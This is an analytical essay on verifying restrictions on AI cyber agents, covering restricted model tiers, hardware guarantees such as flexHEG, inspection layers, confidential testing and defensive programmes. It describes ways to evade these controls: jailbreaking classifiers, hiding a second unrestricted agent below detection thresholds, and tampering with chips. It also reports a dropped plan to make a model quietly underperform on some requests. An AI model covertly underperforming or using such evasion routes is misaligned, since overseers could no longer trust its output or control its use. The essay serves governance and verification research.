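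Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reported in April that OpenAI also planned to release a model similar to Mythos to only a few companies, through a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber. The public version of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, refuses advanced cyber requests that selected users are allowed to make. If those users get useful answers, the system has the skill even though the public version refuses to use it.

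A restricted tier is therefore no evidence that the developer lacks an offensive capability. The limits lie outside the weights, so the developer can lift them for a new customer or for itself without retraining. Anthropic also has "helpful-only" versions of its models, which have no safeguards. A greedy developer would lose little by restricting its customers, since it would keep the full model and might prefer that nobody else had it.

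Outsiders can learn something from a restricted tier if they can see when the restriction applies. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, describes Anthropic's plan to make Fable 5 less effective, without telling the user, on requests that could help rivals build advanced AI. A tester who got a poor answer could not have known whether it came from the model's limits or from a hidden safeguard. After strong objections, Anthropic dropped the plan within 48 hours and switched to a visible handover to Opus 4.8.

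O'Brien and colleagues suggest another way to build two tiers. A developer could filter dangerous knowledge out of the model and keep it in a separate database, which the model could consult only when working for a trusted user. The weights would lack the knowledge in both tiers, so someone who stole them would gain less. But the developer would still have the database, and the method would suit facts about viruses better than skill at attacking networks.

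### When the counterpart fears users more than the developer

A two-tier release can still reassure someone who trusts the developer but fears its customers. Anthropic aims these safeguards at misuse by "bad actors", who don't control the servers that hold the weights. B may be in this position, since it worries about A. If A rents its model, A can't remove the classifiers or freely retrain the weights. B could ask the developer to confirm which tier A uses. The developer would probably need A's consent to answer, but a refusal by A would also give B some information.

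But B shouldn't assume that A is on the public tier. Axios reported that Mythos 5 would be available to cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, and an electricity company is an obvious candidate. A would have a good defensive reason to apply, whether or not it was greedy.

The classifiers also have to work. Rathi and Radford argue that even these defences can be defeated by jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a system into giving forbidden answers, and that people can find such prompts with few resources. Anthropic concluded from its tests of Fable 5 that breaking the cyber safeguards was extremely difficult but not impossible. Anthropic has an interest in that conclusion, but it also used outside testers and offered rewards for successful attacks. Stricter classifiers give more protection but block more legitimate work. Anthropic acknowledges that the wide safety margin it chose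 still causes Fable 5.1 to block some harmless requests.

A could also avoid the developer's limits by running a model with public weights. O'Brien and colleagues reported in 2025 that such models tended to trail closed models in capability by six to twelve months. If that gap persists, a restricted tier keeps a skill from A for about that long, unless the developers of the public models remove it. That may be long enough for B to repair its network, particularly if B can use the restricted model to find the flaws.

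A rival government may be harder to reassure than B. Axios reported that Anthropic said it would deploy Mythos 5 in collaboration with the US government. A government that fears the United States would see that the restrictions apply to the public while the US government helps deploy the unrestricted model.

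## Hardware limits and the search for undeclared systems

Permissions, guardrails and filtered models are software or data, which an owner can copy or replace within hours. Chips are harder to copy or replace because advanced models need specialised ones that only a few companies can make, and each chip can be in only one place at a time. Several researchers therefore want to build limits into the hardware, because such limits might bind even the chip's owner.

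### A processor that guards the chip

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a design called flexHEG. A sealed enclosure holds the AI chip, its memory and a second chip, the guarantee processor, which sits between the AI chip and the outside world. The guarantee processor can read the data and instructions that go in and out, encrypt data, sign statements about what the AI chip has done and, if set up to enforce rules, stop the AI chip from working.

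The signed statements resemble the attestation that B already wanted from A's machines. Enforcement goes further. If A replaced the agreed program, attestation would let B discover the change, whereas an enforcing chip would refuse to run the new program. For A's agent, this might work as follows:

1. A and B agree on a model and on the program that controls its connections, and put the hashes of both into the chip's rules.
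2. When A's staff start a job, the guarantee processor computes the hashes of what they have loaded.
3. If the hashes match, the chip runs the job. Otherwise it stays idle.
4. The guarantee processor signs a record that B can check without seeing A's data.

The example adapts a rule from *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), under which a chip runs only particular models with particular protections switched on.

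Chips can also report jointly. If 500 chips train a model together, each chip's guarantee processor counts that chip's calculations, and the processors then combine their counts. They can certify that the total stayed below an agreed limit without revealing the total.

Hardware doesn't solve the problem that attackers and defenders share many skills. Petrie and colleagues concede that if a model is searching for vulnerabilities, the device can't detect whether its owner wants to repair them or exploit them. The device can enforce only rules about the computation itself, such as which model runs or how much computing a job uses.

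### Changing the rules

The rules are part of the guarantee processor's firmware, the low-level software that runs a device. The processor accepts a new version only if it is signed by the required parties, who could range from the owner alone to a large group of states. Petrie and colleagues suggest making updates compulsory, perhaps every three months, and having chips stop working if they miss one. This would prevent A from keeping outdated rules or delaying the fix for a known flaw.

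If B had to sign every change, A could no longer secretly widen its agent's powers on those chips. But a greedy B could refuse to sign, wait for A's chips to stop, and attack while A's agent was down. Aarne and Petrie include a baseline set of rules as a fallback. If those rules permitted the guard agent, A would keep some protection while the companies argued.

Aarne and Petrie also suggest that owners could bind themselves for a limited time. If A locked its chips to the agreed agent for a year, nobody at A could unlock those chips before the year ended, even if greedier managers took over. B's protection would shrink as the lock neared expiry, so B would want A to renew it well before then.

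The lock would not cover other chips that A bought or rented. Petrie and colleagues point out that a state that can make its own chips could also gradually leave an agreement by producing unrestricted ones.

### Opening the box

If someone tries to break into the enclosure, a detection system wipes the secrets inside, including the key that signs the chip's statements. The chip can then no longer pass as intact. In a more drastic version, the AI chip also destroys itself by blowing many microscopic fuses. Petrie and colleagues keep this mechanism separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely.

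How strong a chip's enclosure must be depends on what the chip has to guarantee. According to *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), a claim about past work needs only an enclosure that shows signs of tampering, because an owner who expects to be caught has reason not to tamper. For a guarantee about future work, the chip must disable itself before its owner can get around the rules.

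The enclosure is meant to guard against the physical attacks that made attestation from A's own building unreliable. But Aarne and Petrie doubt that early versions would be perfectly tamper-proof, so they would add random inspections, cameras and a log of when each chip was switched off.

A state might also sabotage chips in the factory. As one of several safeguards, Aarne and Petrie would have inspectors examine a random sample of finished devices, perhaps one in 1,000. The chance of sampling at least one of *n* sabotaged devices is

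1 − 0.999^*n*.

The chance of detection is 63% if 1,000 devices are compromised but only 1% if ten are. Sampling is therefore much better at preventing a secret training run, which needs many compromised chips, than at preventing model theft. Aarne and Petrie note that a thief may need to compromise only one device to extract a powerful model.

Attestation between states was also vulnerable because a government could order its own chip maker to sign a false statement. To get around this, two rival blocs could each supply a guarantee processor for every device, and the device would lock if the two processors gave different outputs. Each bloc would then need to trust only its own processor and the mechanism that compares the outputs.

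### How far development has come

FlexHEG was still a proposal when its designers described it in April 2025, though companies had built some of the parts. Nvidia's chips offered a form of confidential computing, and Mithril Security and EQTY Lab were working on credible records of how a model was trained. Petrie and Aarne wanted complete systems ready for large-scale use by 2027, in time for the data centres planned for the rest of the decade.

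That target looks hard to meet if the guarantee processor has to be part of the AI chip. Petrie and Aarne estimate that manufacturers would need one to four years to change all the leading designs, and that another 2.7 to 3.9 years would pass before the older chips stopped being useful for the most advanced work. Even if manufacturers had begun in April 2025, the new chips would not have displaced the old ones until about the end of 2028. *AI Verification* (Harack, April 2026) still described new verification tools as something that could make AI governance credible.

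Adapting hardware already in use would be faster. A third party might replace a server's network card with one that acts as the guarantee processor. Manufacturers could also change the firmware of chips so that the chips need regular permission to run. But an attacker with physical access may be able to defeat this restriction by disturbing a chip's voltage at the instant it checks a firmware signature.

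### Licences, locations and links

Chip makers could also offer simpler limits, without a processor that inspects every job:

| Limit | What the chip checks | What the limit makes harder | What A's agent could still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence | Whether a trusted party has renewed its permission to run | Using chips after a theft or a known violation | Attack B before the licence runs out |
| Location | Whether it is close enough to a trusted landmark | Moving chips to a secret site or another country | Attack B over the internet from A's own building |
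| Links | How many other chips it is working with | Training a large model | Run as separate copies on a few chips each |

The location limit provides less reassurance about an agent than it did about a missile, because a missile has to travel to its target, while an agent can break into B's network without its chips being moved. Location checks are better suited to export controls, where a government wants to know whether a buyer has resold the chips it bought.

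A licence gives more control, but someone has to decide when to withhold it. Petrie and Aarne suggest making renewal depend on evidence that the owner has kept to the rules. Whoever issues the licences could also use them as a threat, since an owner would lose its computing power without one.

Limits on links work best if developers have to train large models on many closely connected chips. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, deliberately assume instead that developers will be able to spread training across many data centres with little loss of efficiency. In that case, inspectors would have to watch small sites as well as large ones. Aarne and Petrie doubt that anyone will ever train a leading model across large numbers of home computers.

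### What a limit on computing power prevents

Suppose A's chips can run ten copies of an agent, and each copy attacks one network an hour, for a total of 240 attempts a day. If one attempt in 500 succeeds (the attacker's break-even rate in the earlier example), A breaks into a network about every two days. With 5,000 copies, it would break into about 240 networks a day. A limit on computing power could therefore prevent most of the harm from mass attacks.

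A hardware limit would protect B much less if B were A's only target. If each copy made one independent attempt an hour on B's network, with a 5% chance of success, ten copies would have a 40% chance of getting in within an hour and a 99.8% chance within twelve. A might not need any copies if one of its staff had obtained a password.

A small amount of computing power is also enough to modify a model. O'Brien's team used two graphics processors for its 17-hour attempt to teach filtered models dangerous biology. Aarne and Petrie would probably exempt consumer graphics chips from the rules, but accept that malicious people could use those chips to fine-tune and run models. They think such people would pose little threat if flexHEGs kept them from getting the weights of powerful models. That protection wouldn't cover models whose weights are already public.

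Hardware limits are best suited to training new frontier models, because that is the most computing-intensive activity. Even there, a fixed limit is unlikely to last. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that chips keep improving and new algorithms need fewer of them, which makes a given capability easier to reach. They think verification can give defenders time to prepare before a dangerous capability spreads.

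### Proving that nothing is hidden

B also worried that A might openly restrict one agent and secretly run a second. Harack and colleagues describe an asymmetry in the burden of proof. A state can prove that it has a capability by demonstrating it. For example, the established way to prove possession of nuclear weapons is to detonate one. To show that it lacks a capability, or that no team in the country is working on one, a state has to supply many kinds of evidence, and doubts may remain.

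Inspectors usually start with a state's declarations, because these contain specific claims they can check. They also look for omissions, using sources such as satellite images or intelligence reports. They can also count a resource that every hidden project would need, such as AI chips. If records show that a country has received 100,000 chips and inspectors have accounted for the work of 97,000, a hidden project could use at most 3,000. That limit depends on complete records, and Harack and colleagues warn that a country might also make chips in secret.

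In July 2025, Harack and colleagues judged how well states could verify different agreements at the time, and how well they could do so after five years of serious effort:

| Agreement | In 2025 | After five years of effort |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing AI chips | Yes, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse | Yes, with the same condition |
| Pooling resources for a common goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detecting and responding to AI emergencies in computer systems | No | Maybe |
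| Regulating the work done in data centres | No | Yes |
| Regulating AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

A's agent seems to belong in the fourth row because it would run in a data centre, but it could also serve as a weapon. Harack and colleagues think robust agreements on the production of cyberweapons are infeasible because states can develop and stockpile them in secret. Verifying the work of known data centres would not rule out an attack tool on a few machines elsewhere.

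### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues divide the task into four parts. Inspectors must establish that:

- declared work really took place as described
- the declared models, data and code obey the rules
- known data centres do no significant undeclared work
- there are no large hidden data centres or scattered collections of chips

A cheater needs to get past only one of these checks. If inspectors caught 95% of false declarations but only 30% of hidden data centres, a sensible cheater would build a hidden data centre, and inspectors would catch it only about 30% of the time.

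Baker and colleagues propose six layers, each of which could eventually perform all four checks by itself:

| Layer | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips record their own activity for confidential analysis | Hackers may defeat them, and the supplier may be untrustworthy |
| Network taps | Devices that both sides have examined compare the traffic between chips with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
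| Physical sensors | Power meters, for example, show how much work the chips did, and inspectors rerun part of the declared work | The methods for matching readings to work are unfinished |
| Whistleblowers | Protected channels and rewards encourage staff to report violations | Few people may know, and they may be loyal |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | People may lie convincingly |
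| Intelligence agencies | States spy on each other | The findings are hard for others to check |

If three of the layers each had a 50% chance of exposing a hidden data centre, and they failed independently, the combined chance would be 87.5%. But some would probably fail together. For example, a state that kept a project to a few loyal people would defeat both the whistleblower programme and the interviews.

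The last three layers need little new technology, so states could introduce them soonest. Harack and colleagues think these layers are too unreliable to support an agreement on their own. Baker and colleagues expect that people could get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress, including on chip security. Baker and colleagues' working paper draws on 18 expert interviews, and nobody has yet tested the six layers together.

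The two groups also favour different technical solutions. Baker and colleagues stress that features inside the chip could eventually leave the smallest margins of error. Harack and colleagues prefer devices outside the chip, which they think developers might design and install in as little as several months of focused work. New features inside the chip would take years to spread, and outsiders can't fully examine a finished advanced chip without destroying it.

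### How small an agent could escape

The six layers are designed for activities that use thousands of advanced chips for several months. Suppose the threshold is 2,000 chips for three months, and one copy of an agent needs eight chips. A state could then run almost 250 copies continuously for three months without reaching the threshold. The number might be much higher, since a group of chips can often serve several copies at once.

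Small agents could also run undetected inside known data centres. If sensors measure the work of 20,000 chips to within 2%, an undeclared project could use 400 of them, enough to run 50 copies of an agent, and its work would fall within the measurement error. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that small deployments could escape detection this way. They also doubt that whistleblowers or interviews would reliably expose such deployments, because so few people need to know about them.

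The more people a project involves, the more likely it is that somebody will report it. If each person has a 2% chance of doing so in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one report that year is roughly 98% for a project of 200 people and 6% for a project of three. A needs only a manager, an engineer and a cloud account to run a second agent against B.

Baker and colleagues see a possible exception. Security features in chips or network taps might keep a model's weights encrypted and usable only on approved chips. Inspectors could then know about every use of that model, however small. This would help A and B if the only models able to break into B's network were controlled this way.

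Most work on verifying AI agreements addresses development rather than deployment. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) covers detecting unauthorised development and leaves unauthorised deployment for future research. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) focuses on locating computing hardware, ruling out large training runs and checking that test results are authentic. A's second agent would be a new use of an existing model, so it might involve no training.

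B may have one advantage over a state inspecting another state. Petrie and Aarne note that under domestic rules, trusted intermediaries such as cloud providers could verify how customers use their chips. If A agreed, its usual provider could tell B which models A was renting. But A could open an account with another provider under a different name, or buy eight chips and hide them.

### What an inspection exposes

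B might demand a complete search of A's computers. Coe and Vaynman (2020) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that this kind of demand is the main reason states so seldom agree to limit their weapons. Monitoring has to reveal enough to show that a state is complying, but not so much that it threatens the state's security. Their evidence includes Iraq's weapons programmes after the Gulf War and great-power arms competition between the world wars. Harack and colleagues write that Saddam Hussein obstructed United Nations inspectors partly because he feared that foreign powers would use what they learned about his security apparatus to attack his regime.

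This could stop A from reassuring B. In the earlier example, B's trust was worth 20 to A, and the restriction lowered a security-seeking A's payoff by only 5. Suppose a full search would reveal A's defences, and a greedy B could use that knowledge to lower A's payoff by 60. If A thinks there is a 30% chance that B is greedy, its expected loss from the search is 18. The restriction brings the total loss to 23, which is more than B's trust is worth, so even a security-seeking A refuses. B can't easily tell this refusal from that of a greedy A with something to hide.

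A narrower search that exposed A to only 20 in damage would give A an expected loss of 6, which A would accept. But B might consider that search too weak. An agreement is possible only if some inspection reveals enough for B and keeps A's expected loss at a level A will accept.

Model weights and network defences are hard to inspect safely. Anyone who copies the weights has the model, so A's supplier could lose its most valuable asset, and B could gain a model capable of attacks. A's network maps could help a greedy B plan an attack. Chip ownership is less sensitive. Baker and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. Armed forces may still refuse to reveal the location of chips they consider essential to their power.

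A state gives up less by accepting inspection when the other side already has the information. Harack and colleagues note that states' own monitoring made some agreements workable, including the naval treaties of the early twentieth century. But B can't monitor the inside of A's network unless it breaks in.

### Neutron readings and software

A sufficiently narrow measurement can avoid most of the trade-off. For example, the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, whose first stage looked similar from the outside. Inspectors could use neutron readings to tell the two apart without requiring the Soviet Union to hand over the missile's design.

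Software gives no comparable outward sign. Sensors can estimate how much work A's chips are doing from their heat and power draw. But an agent that repairs a flaw on A's server and one that exploits the same flaw on B's could use the same model on the same chips for the same length of time. Sensors would be more useful for checking a claim that the chips were idle or had done no more work than A declared.

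### Checks that reveal only an answer

Harack and colleagues describe a way to create a narrow measurement for software. It relies on a neutral data centre that both sides help to build and secure, and on cryptographic commitments, which are short codes that fix a piece of data without revealing it. Applied to A's agent, the procedure would be:

1. While the agent runs, trusted hardware produces commitments to its model, its program and its records.
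2. A later sends the data itself to the neutral data centre in encrypted form.
3. The data centre checks that the data matches the commitments, so A can't substitute a harmless version.
4. B sends in secret tests, and the data centre runs them.
5. B learns only whether A's agent passed.

The tests stay secret so that A can't prepare its agent to pass them. A could still examine the rules for the tests in advance, which might, for example, forbid B from reading individual weights. The UK AI Security Institute has already run a pilot of confidential safety tests with Anthropic and OpenMined, an organisation that develops privacy technology. But Baker and colleagues expect that hackers could defeat current versions of the hardware.

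Such checks would protect weights well. A thousand pass-or-fail answers contain at most 1,000 bits, or 125 bytes, while a large model takes up billions of bytes. Network defences are harder to protect because a single answer can be valuable. Twenty well-chosen yes-or-no questions can pick out one machine among a million, so a greedy B could design its tests to find the server that A's agent doesn't watch. A and B would have to limit what the tests cover as well as how much they reveal. For example, they could allow tests of what the agent can do to outside machines but not of how it protects A's own.

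The neutral data centre can test only what A sends it and what the trusted hardware has recorded. If A runs a second agent on unregistered chips, the data centre has no commitments to compare and no data to test. B would have to rely on A's staff to report that agent, or on B's own logs to detect it during an attack.

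## Defensive technology priorities as evidence of intent

B can't search every computer for a second agent, but it can see what A and A's supplier do in public. Suppose the supplier spends heavily on repairing software and gives its best cyber model to defenders first. A security-seeking company might well do this, and two leading developers did in 2026. How much B should infer from this depends mainly on who ends up protected.

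### What makes a technology defensive

*Differential technology development* (2022), a working paper from Oxford, proposes that governments and funders influence the order in which technologies arrive. They would delay technologies that increase risk and speed up those that reduce it:

- defensive technologies, which limit the harm that another technology can do
- safety technologies, which make the risky technology itself less dangerous
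- substitutes, which bring similar benefits at lower risk, as low-emission energy does

Sandbrink et al. (2024) developed the idea in a peer-reviewed article, *Risk-sensitive innovation*. They stress that it works only if people can foresee a technology's effects and change its timing, and they think both are sometimes possible.

Whether a technology meets this standard depends on circumstances. A model that finds software flaws would reduce risk if defenders had it a year before attackers, but increase risk if attackers had it first.

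Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, sets a stricter standard in *d/acc* (2025), short for decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration. He wants technologies that shift the balance towards defence without giving central authorities more power, because he worries that a central protector can itself become the source of danger. The technologies should also keep people safe without assuming that "the good guys (or good AIs) are in charge". That requires tools that are naturally better at building and protecting than at destroying, such as indoor air filters.

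Applying the two standards to software is an inference, but they give different results:

| Technology | Does it reduce risk if it arrives early? | Is it safe in anyone's hands? | Does it work without a gatekeeper? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air filter | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Published patch | Yes, once people install it | Mostly, though it can reveal the old flaw to attackers | Yes |
| Flaw-finding model for approved defenders | Yes, if they use their head start | No | No |

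B can benefit from an air filter or a patch without knowing A's motives, but with the flaw-finding model, B has to trust both the gatekeeper and everyone the gatekeeper approves.

### Project Glasswing

In April 2026, Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview before releasing any model of that strength to the public. It wanted them to repair important software before attackers had similar models. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws by late May. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of the Firefox browser. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* later announced about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, in sectors such as power, water and healthcare.

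Anthropic also searches open-source software itself and reports flaws to the maintainers, who are often volunteers. Anthropic (2026) gave these totals for 2 November:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates that Claude models found | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers, with or without review | 5,087 |
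| Known to have a released patch | 629 |

Finding flaws has become much easier than fixing them. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to write patches.

Anthropic engaged the six firms that reviewed the findings, so they are not fully independent. The maintainers are a better check. Garrity (2026) reports in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* that, of the flaws both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that severely.

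Garrity's employer, VulnCheck, sells information about vulnerabilities and has followed the project since April. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) found only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, compared with 629 on its dashboard. It also describes 34 reports sent to the maintainers of curl, a program for transferring data. The maintainers decided that 19 were not vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low severity and had yet to assess the other nine. These reports came from a newer scanning service that leaves the checking to maintainers, so they don't directly contradict the 94.2% confirmation rate for reviewed findings, but they suggest that the unreviewed candidates include many more false alarms.

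The security expert Bruce Schneier complained that Anthropic withheld details of security flaws in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* and asked for trust. Anthropic has a good reason to withhold them, since publishing an unpatched flaw would help attackers. It partly answers the objection by publishing a hash of each flaw it has reported or plans to report. Once it reveals the details, anyone can check that they match the hash. But the hashes can't show that the list is complete, and the commitment dates come from Anthropic's own records.

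### Daybreak

OpenAI's programme, Daybreak, also combines wider access for defenders with repairs to open-source software. By September it covered 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces, according to OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026). OpenAI committed $1 billion to subsidised access, training and support, which it hoped defenders would use within six months. Water utilities, electric grid operators and local governments in the United States would come first, followed by partner countries.

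OpenAI itself reported most of the published results. Help Net Security's *OpenAI wants AI to fix vulnerabilities, not just find them* (2026) repeats the figure of more than 500,000 findings fixed across 30,000 codebases, but an automated process decided which findings counted as fixed.

A later announcement shows how hard it is to interpret these programmes from outside. In November, OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model that had worked on 948 possible flaws in the core of the Linux operating system. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026) compares a CyberScoop report that the model had developed exploits for the flaws with a TechCrunch report that it had prepared patches. Both could be true, since an exploit helps to prove that a flaw matters, but a wary rival would care a great deal about the difference.

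### What a counterpart can infer

A greedy developer might also want most of what a billion dollars of subsidised access buys, because such access attracts customers, pleases governments and protects the systems on which the developer depends. The spending is largely a sunk cost, which a greedy developer may be at least as willing to pay as a security-seeking one. If 90% of security-seeking developers and 80% of greedy ones would run such a programme, seeing one should raise B's probability that the developer is security-seeking only from 50% to 53%.

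A rival government can learn something about intent from who benefits from a defensive programme, but what it learns may not reassure it. Anthropic planned to expand Glasswing with the US and allied governments, and Daybreak's approved users include defence organisations. A government outside these programmes would see its opponents' networks become more secure and some of those opponents gain a tool that can also be used to attack.

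Another worry is that many flaws were found but not fixed. Even if all 629 patches repaired flaws that the outside firms had confirmed, another 5,380 confirmed flaws had no patch that Anthropic knew of. Some of these will be duplicates or have unannounced fixes, but a rival that runs the same software could see the rest as a stockpile of ways into its own systems, even if Anthropic never meant to build one.

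### Missile defence and Reagan's offer

Even a defence that nobody can use as a weapon may frighten a rival. In March 1983, President Ronald Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research programme for a shield against nuclear missiles. He conceded in the same speech that defences combined with offensive weapons could look like part of an aggressive policy.

Suppose two states have 1,000 warheads each, and one of them builds a shield that can stop 100. If the other state attacks first with all its warheads, 900 get through. But if the shield's owner attacks first and destroys 900 warheads on the ground, the shield can stop all 100 that remain. The shield therefore does little to protect its owner from a first strike but helps a great deal if the owner strikes first. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit missile defences tightly, partly because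 of this danger.

At the Reykjavik summit in October 1986, Reagan proposed that both countries eliminate their ballistic missiles over ten years. To remove Soviet fears about the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), he promised that the United States would then share its defences. Gorbachev replied that he could not take the promise seriously from a country that wouldn't share oil equipment, machine tools or even milking machines. He wanted SDI research confined to the laboratory for ten years. Reagan refused, and the summit ended without an agreement.

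Reagan may have been sincere, but Gorbachev could still reasonably doubt his offer to share the shield. The United States would have had to deliver long after Reagan left office, and a later president could have dropped the promise. Sharing the design would also have helped Soviet engineers look for ways to defeat the shield, so even a security-seeking president would have had a reason to back out. A shield that the two countries built together from the start would have been better evidence of intent, since neither would have had to wait for the other to share it.

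The same logic can apply to A's agent. Suppose a greedy A would gain 30 by robbing B, but B would have a 90% chance of striking back and doing 40 in damage. A expects to lose 36, more than it would gain, so it leaves B alone. A's agent then repairs A's network, which cuts B's chance of striking back to 20%. A now expects to lose only 8, so it attacks. This matters more between states than between companies, which usually can't lawfully break into an attacker's machines and would call the police instead.

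### Repairs that also protect the rival

A can avoid this problem by giving the protection to B as well. In the earlier case, A's agent finds a flaw in mail software that both companies use. If A repairs only its own server, A is safe but still knows a way into B's. If A reports the flaw and the software's maker publishes a patch, B can install it and remove A's way in.

Reporting the flaw can meet the separation condition. Suppose that, for either type of A, reporting takes staff time worth 1 and earns trust worth 5. A security-seeking A gains 4 by reporting. A greedy A would also give up a way into B worth 10, for a net loss of 6, so it stays silent.

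The open-source parts of Glasswing and Daybreak come closest to this. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* describes a two-month effort to fix critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use. The security company Calif found one of the flaws with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and PHP's maintainers led the repairs. Anyone who runs PHP can install the new version, including people in countries that OpenAI would never approve for Daybreak.

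The head start is unequal, though. In the PHP case, companies such as Cloudflare helped prepare protections before the public learned of the flaws. The software industry's usual convention also lets a finder wait 90 days before disclosing a flaw, so a greedy finder could report everything and still have weeks to attack. After disclosure, a counterpart with old equipment might be worse off than before, because attackers can use the patch to locate the flaw and the counterpart can't install it quickly.

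A greedy A could also withhold a flaw. If one flaw is enough to break into B, an A that knows of ten can report nine and lose almost none of its ability to break in. B sees nine seemingly generous reports and has no way to tell that A knows of a tenth flaw.

B can best protect itself against this by finding the missing flaw. Different searchers often find the same flaws. The security company Wiz discovered the PHP flaws independently, and VulnCheck reports that duplicates in Anthropic's ledger rose from two in early September to 1,670 in early November. VulnCheck thinks that the longer findings are held, the more likely somebody else is to find the same flaws. A secret stockpile therefore loses value over time, though nobody knows how quickly this happens for the most important flaws.

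A could speed this up by giving B the tool that found the flaws, which would make hoarding less useful but wouldn't end it. If B's copy has an 80% chance of finding each flaw, B would miss a single flaw that A had kept back 20% of the time. If A kept back three, and the chances were independent, B would miss at least one 49% of the time.

It also gives B a better means of attack, and A may doubt B's motives as much as B doubts A's. Current programmes avoid this risk. Under OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026), security companies can use the strongest models on behalf of customers, who never get direct access. The safeguards can include identity checks, limits on what a partner may test, and logs. OpenAI can presumably also withdraw a partner's access. CyberScoop quotes OpenAI's view that it isn't "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend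 themselves", but OpenAI still makes much of that decision by approving each organisation.

Some shared defences reveal less about intent. Mittelsteadt and colleagues propose an Agentic Cybersecurity Exchange, a global body through which AI developers, cloud companies and others would share signs of attacks by agents. If A and B both reported to it, A would be helping to build a system that could expose its own agent. But a greedy A could also join and report selectively, or study the exchange to learn what it detects. Buterin suggests making the owners of equipment liable if an AI hacks into it and uses it to cause a catastrophe. Every owner would then have a reason to secure its machines, whether or not it wanted to reassure anyone.

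The weak and strong forms of the proposal compare as follows:

| Act | Who benefits | Can the giver take it back? |
|---|---|---|
| Repairing only one's own systems | The owner, which may then be safer to attack from | It has given nothing away |
| Promising to share a defence later | Nobody until delivery | Yes |
| Giving approved defenders access to a model | Those defenders and the people they protect | It can end access, but completed repairs remain |
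| Joining a shared detection exchange | All members | It can stop reporting, but others keep past reports |
| Giving a rival a copy of a tool | The rival, for defence or attack | No |
| Publishing patches for common software | Everyone who installs them, including rivals | No |

Publishing patches does best on both counts, because it protects B directly and A can't restore the flaw on machines that already have the patch. But each patch fixes only the flaw it was written for, and new versions of the software will introduce others. B would have to keep checking whether A reports those too, and how quickly.

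## What it costs a greedy agent to imitate a restricted one

A greedy A can publish nine software flaws, keep the tenth, and still appear generous to B. It can exploit similar gaps in permissions, attestation, filtered models and chip limits. How far B should trust a restriction therefore depends on how much a greedy A would have to give up, and risk, to fake it.

### When imitation pays

A simple accounting helps here, though all its numbers are illustrative. Let *G* be what a greedy A gains by winning B's trust and then attacking, *F* the cost of faking the restriction, *D* the chance that B detects the fake, and *L* the penalty if B does. Imitation pays if

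*G* > *F* + *DL*.

Suppose A gains 60 by faking, loses 5 in doing so, and loses another 100 if detected. The chance of detection must then reach 55% to deter A. At 40%, A expects to lose 45 in total and gain 60, so it goes ahead.

Raising A's cost of faking from 5 to 30 lowers the chance of detection needed to deter it to 30%. But if the cost stays at 5 and the penalty is only 40, A comes out ahead even when B is certain to catch it. The formula also assumes that A keeps its gains after B catches it. If any detection came before the attack, A would lose the gain too, and a 34% chance of detection would deter it at the original cost and penalty.

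Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, rely much less on verification. They consider a treaty between states not to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. A state that races alone gets 2, and the one left behind gets 0. A state therefore does better on average by holding back if it thinks there is more than an 11% chance that the other will too, so even poor verification could be enough. But both states prefer mutual restraint to every other outcome, so neither is greedy. If A is greedy, it would rather exploit B than cooperate, and only the risk of getting caught holds it back.

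### Four ways to imitate

The cheapest way to imitate a restricted agent is to keep a second, unrestricted agent. A state that scraps a bomber has one bomber fewer, but a company that restricts one copy of a model can start an unrestricted copy from the same file. The second copy may need only a few rented chips, and inspecting the declared agent won't reveal it.

A could also have someone else carry out the attack. For example, A's guard agent could find a flaw in B's mail software, as its permissions allow, and a manager at A could pass the details to a criminal group. The agent would have stayed within its limits. This probably costs A more than a second agent would, because the group wants payment and might later blackmail A or talk to the police. B would notice the attack but might never trace it to A. If A and B are states, an ally of A could carry out the attack instead.

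A could also accept the limits, save an unrestricted copy of the model, and restore the capability once B stops looking. The danger depends mostly on how long A takes to restore it. Suppose A needs 30 days to regain the ability to attack, and B needs 10 days to prepare once it notices. A could start right after an inspection, so B has to inspect at least every 20 days. If A needs only 10 minutes, inspections can't give B enough warning, and B needs continuous attestation or better defences of its own.

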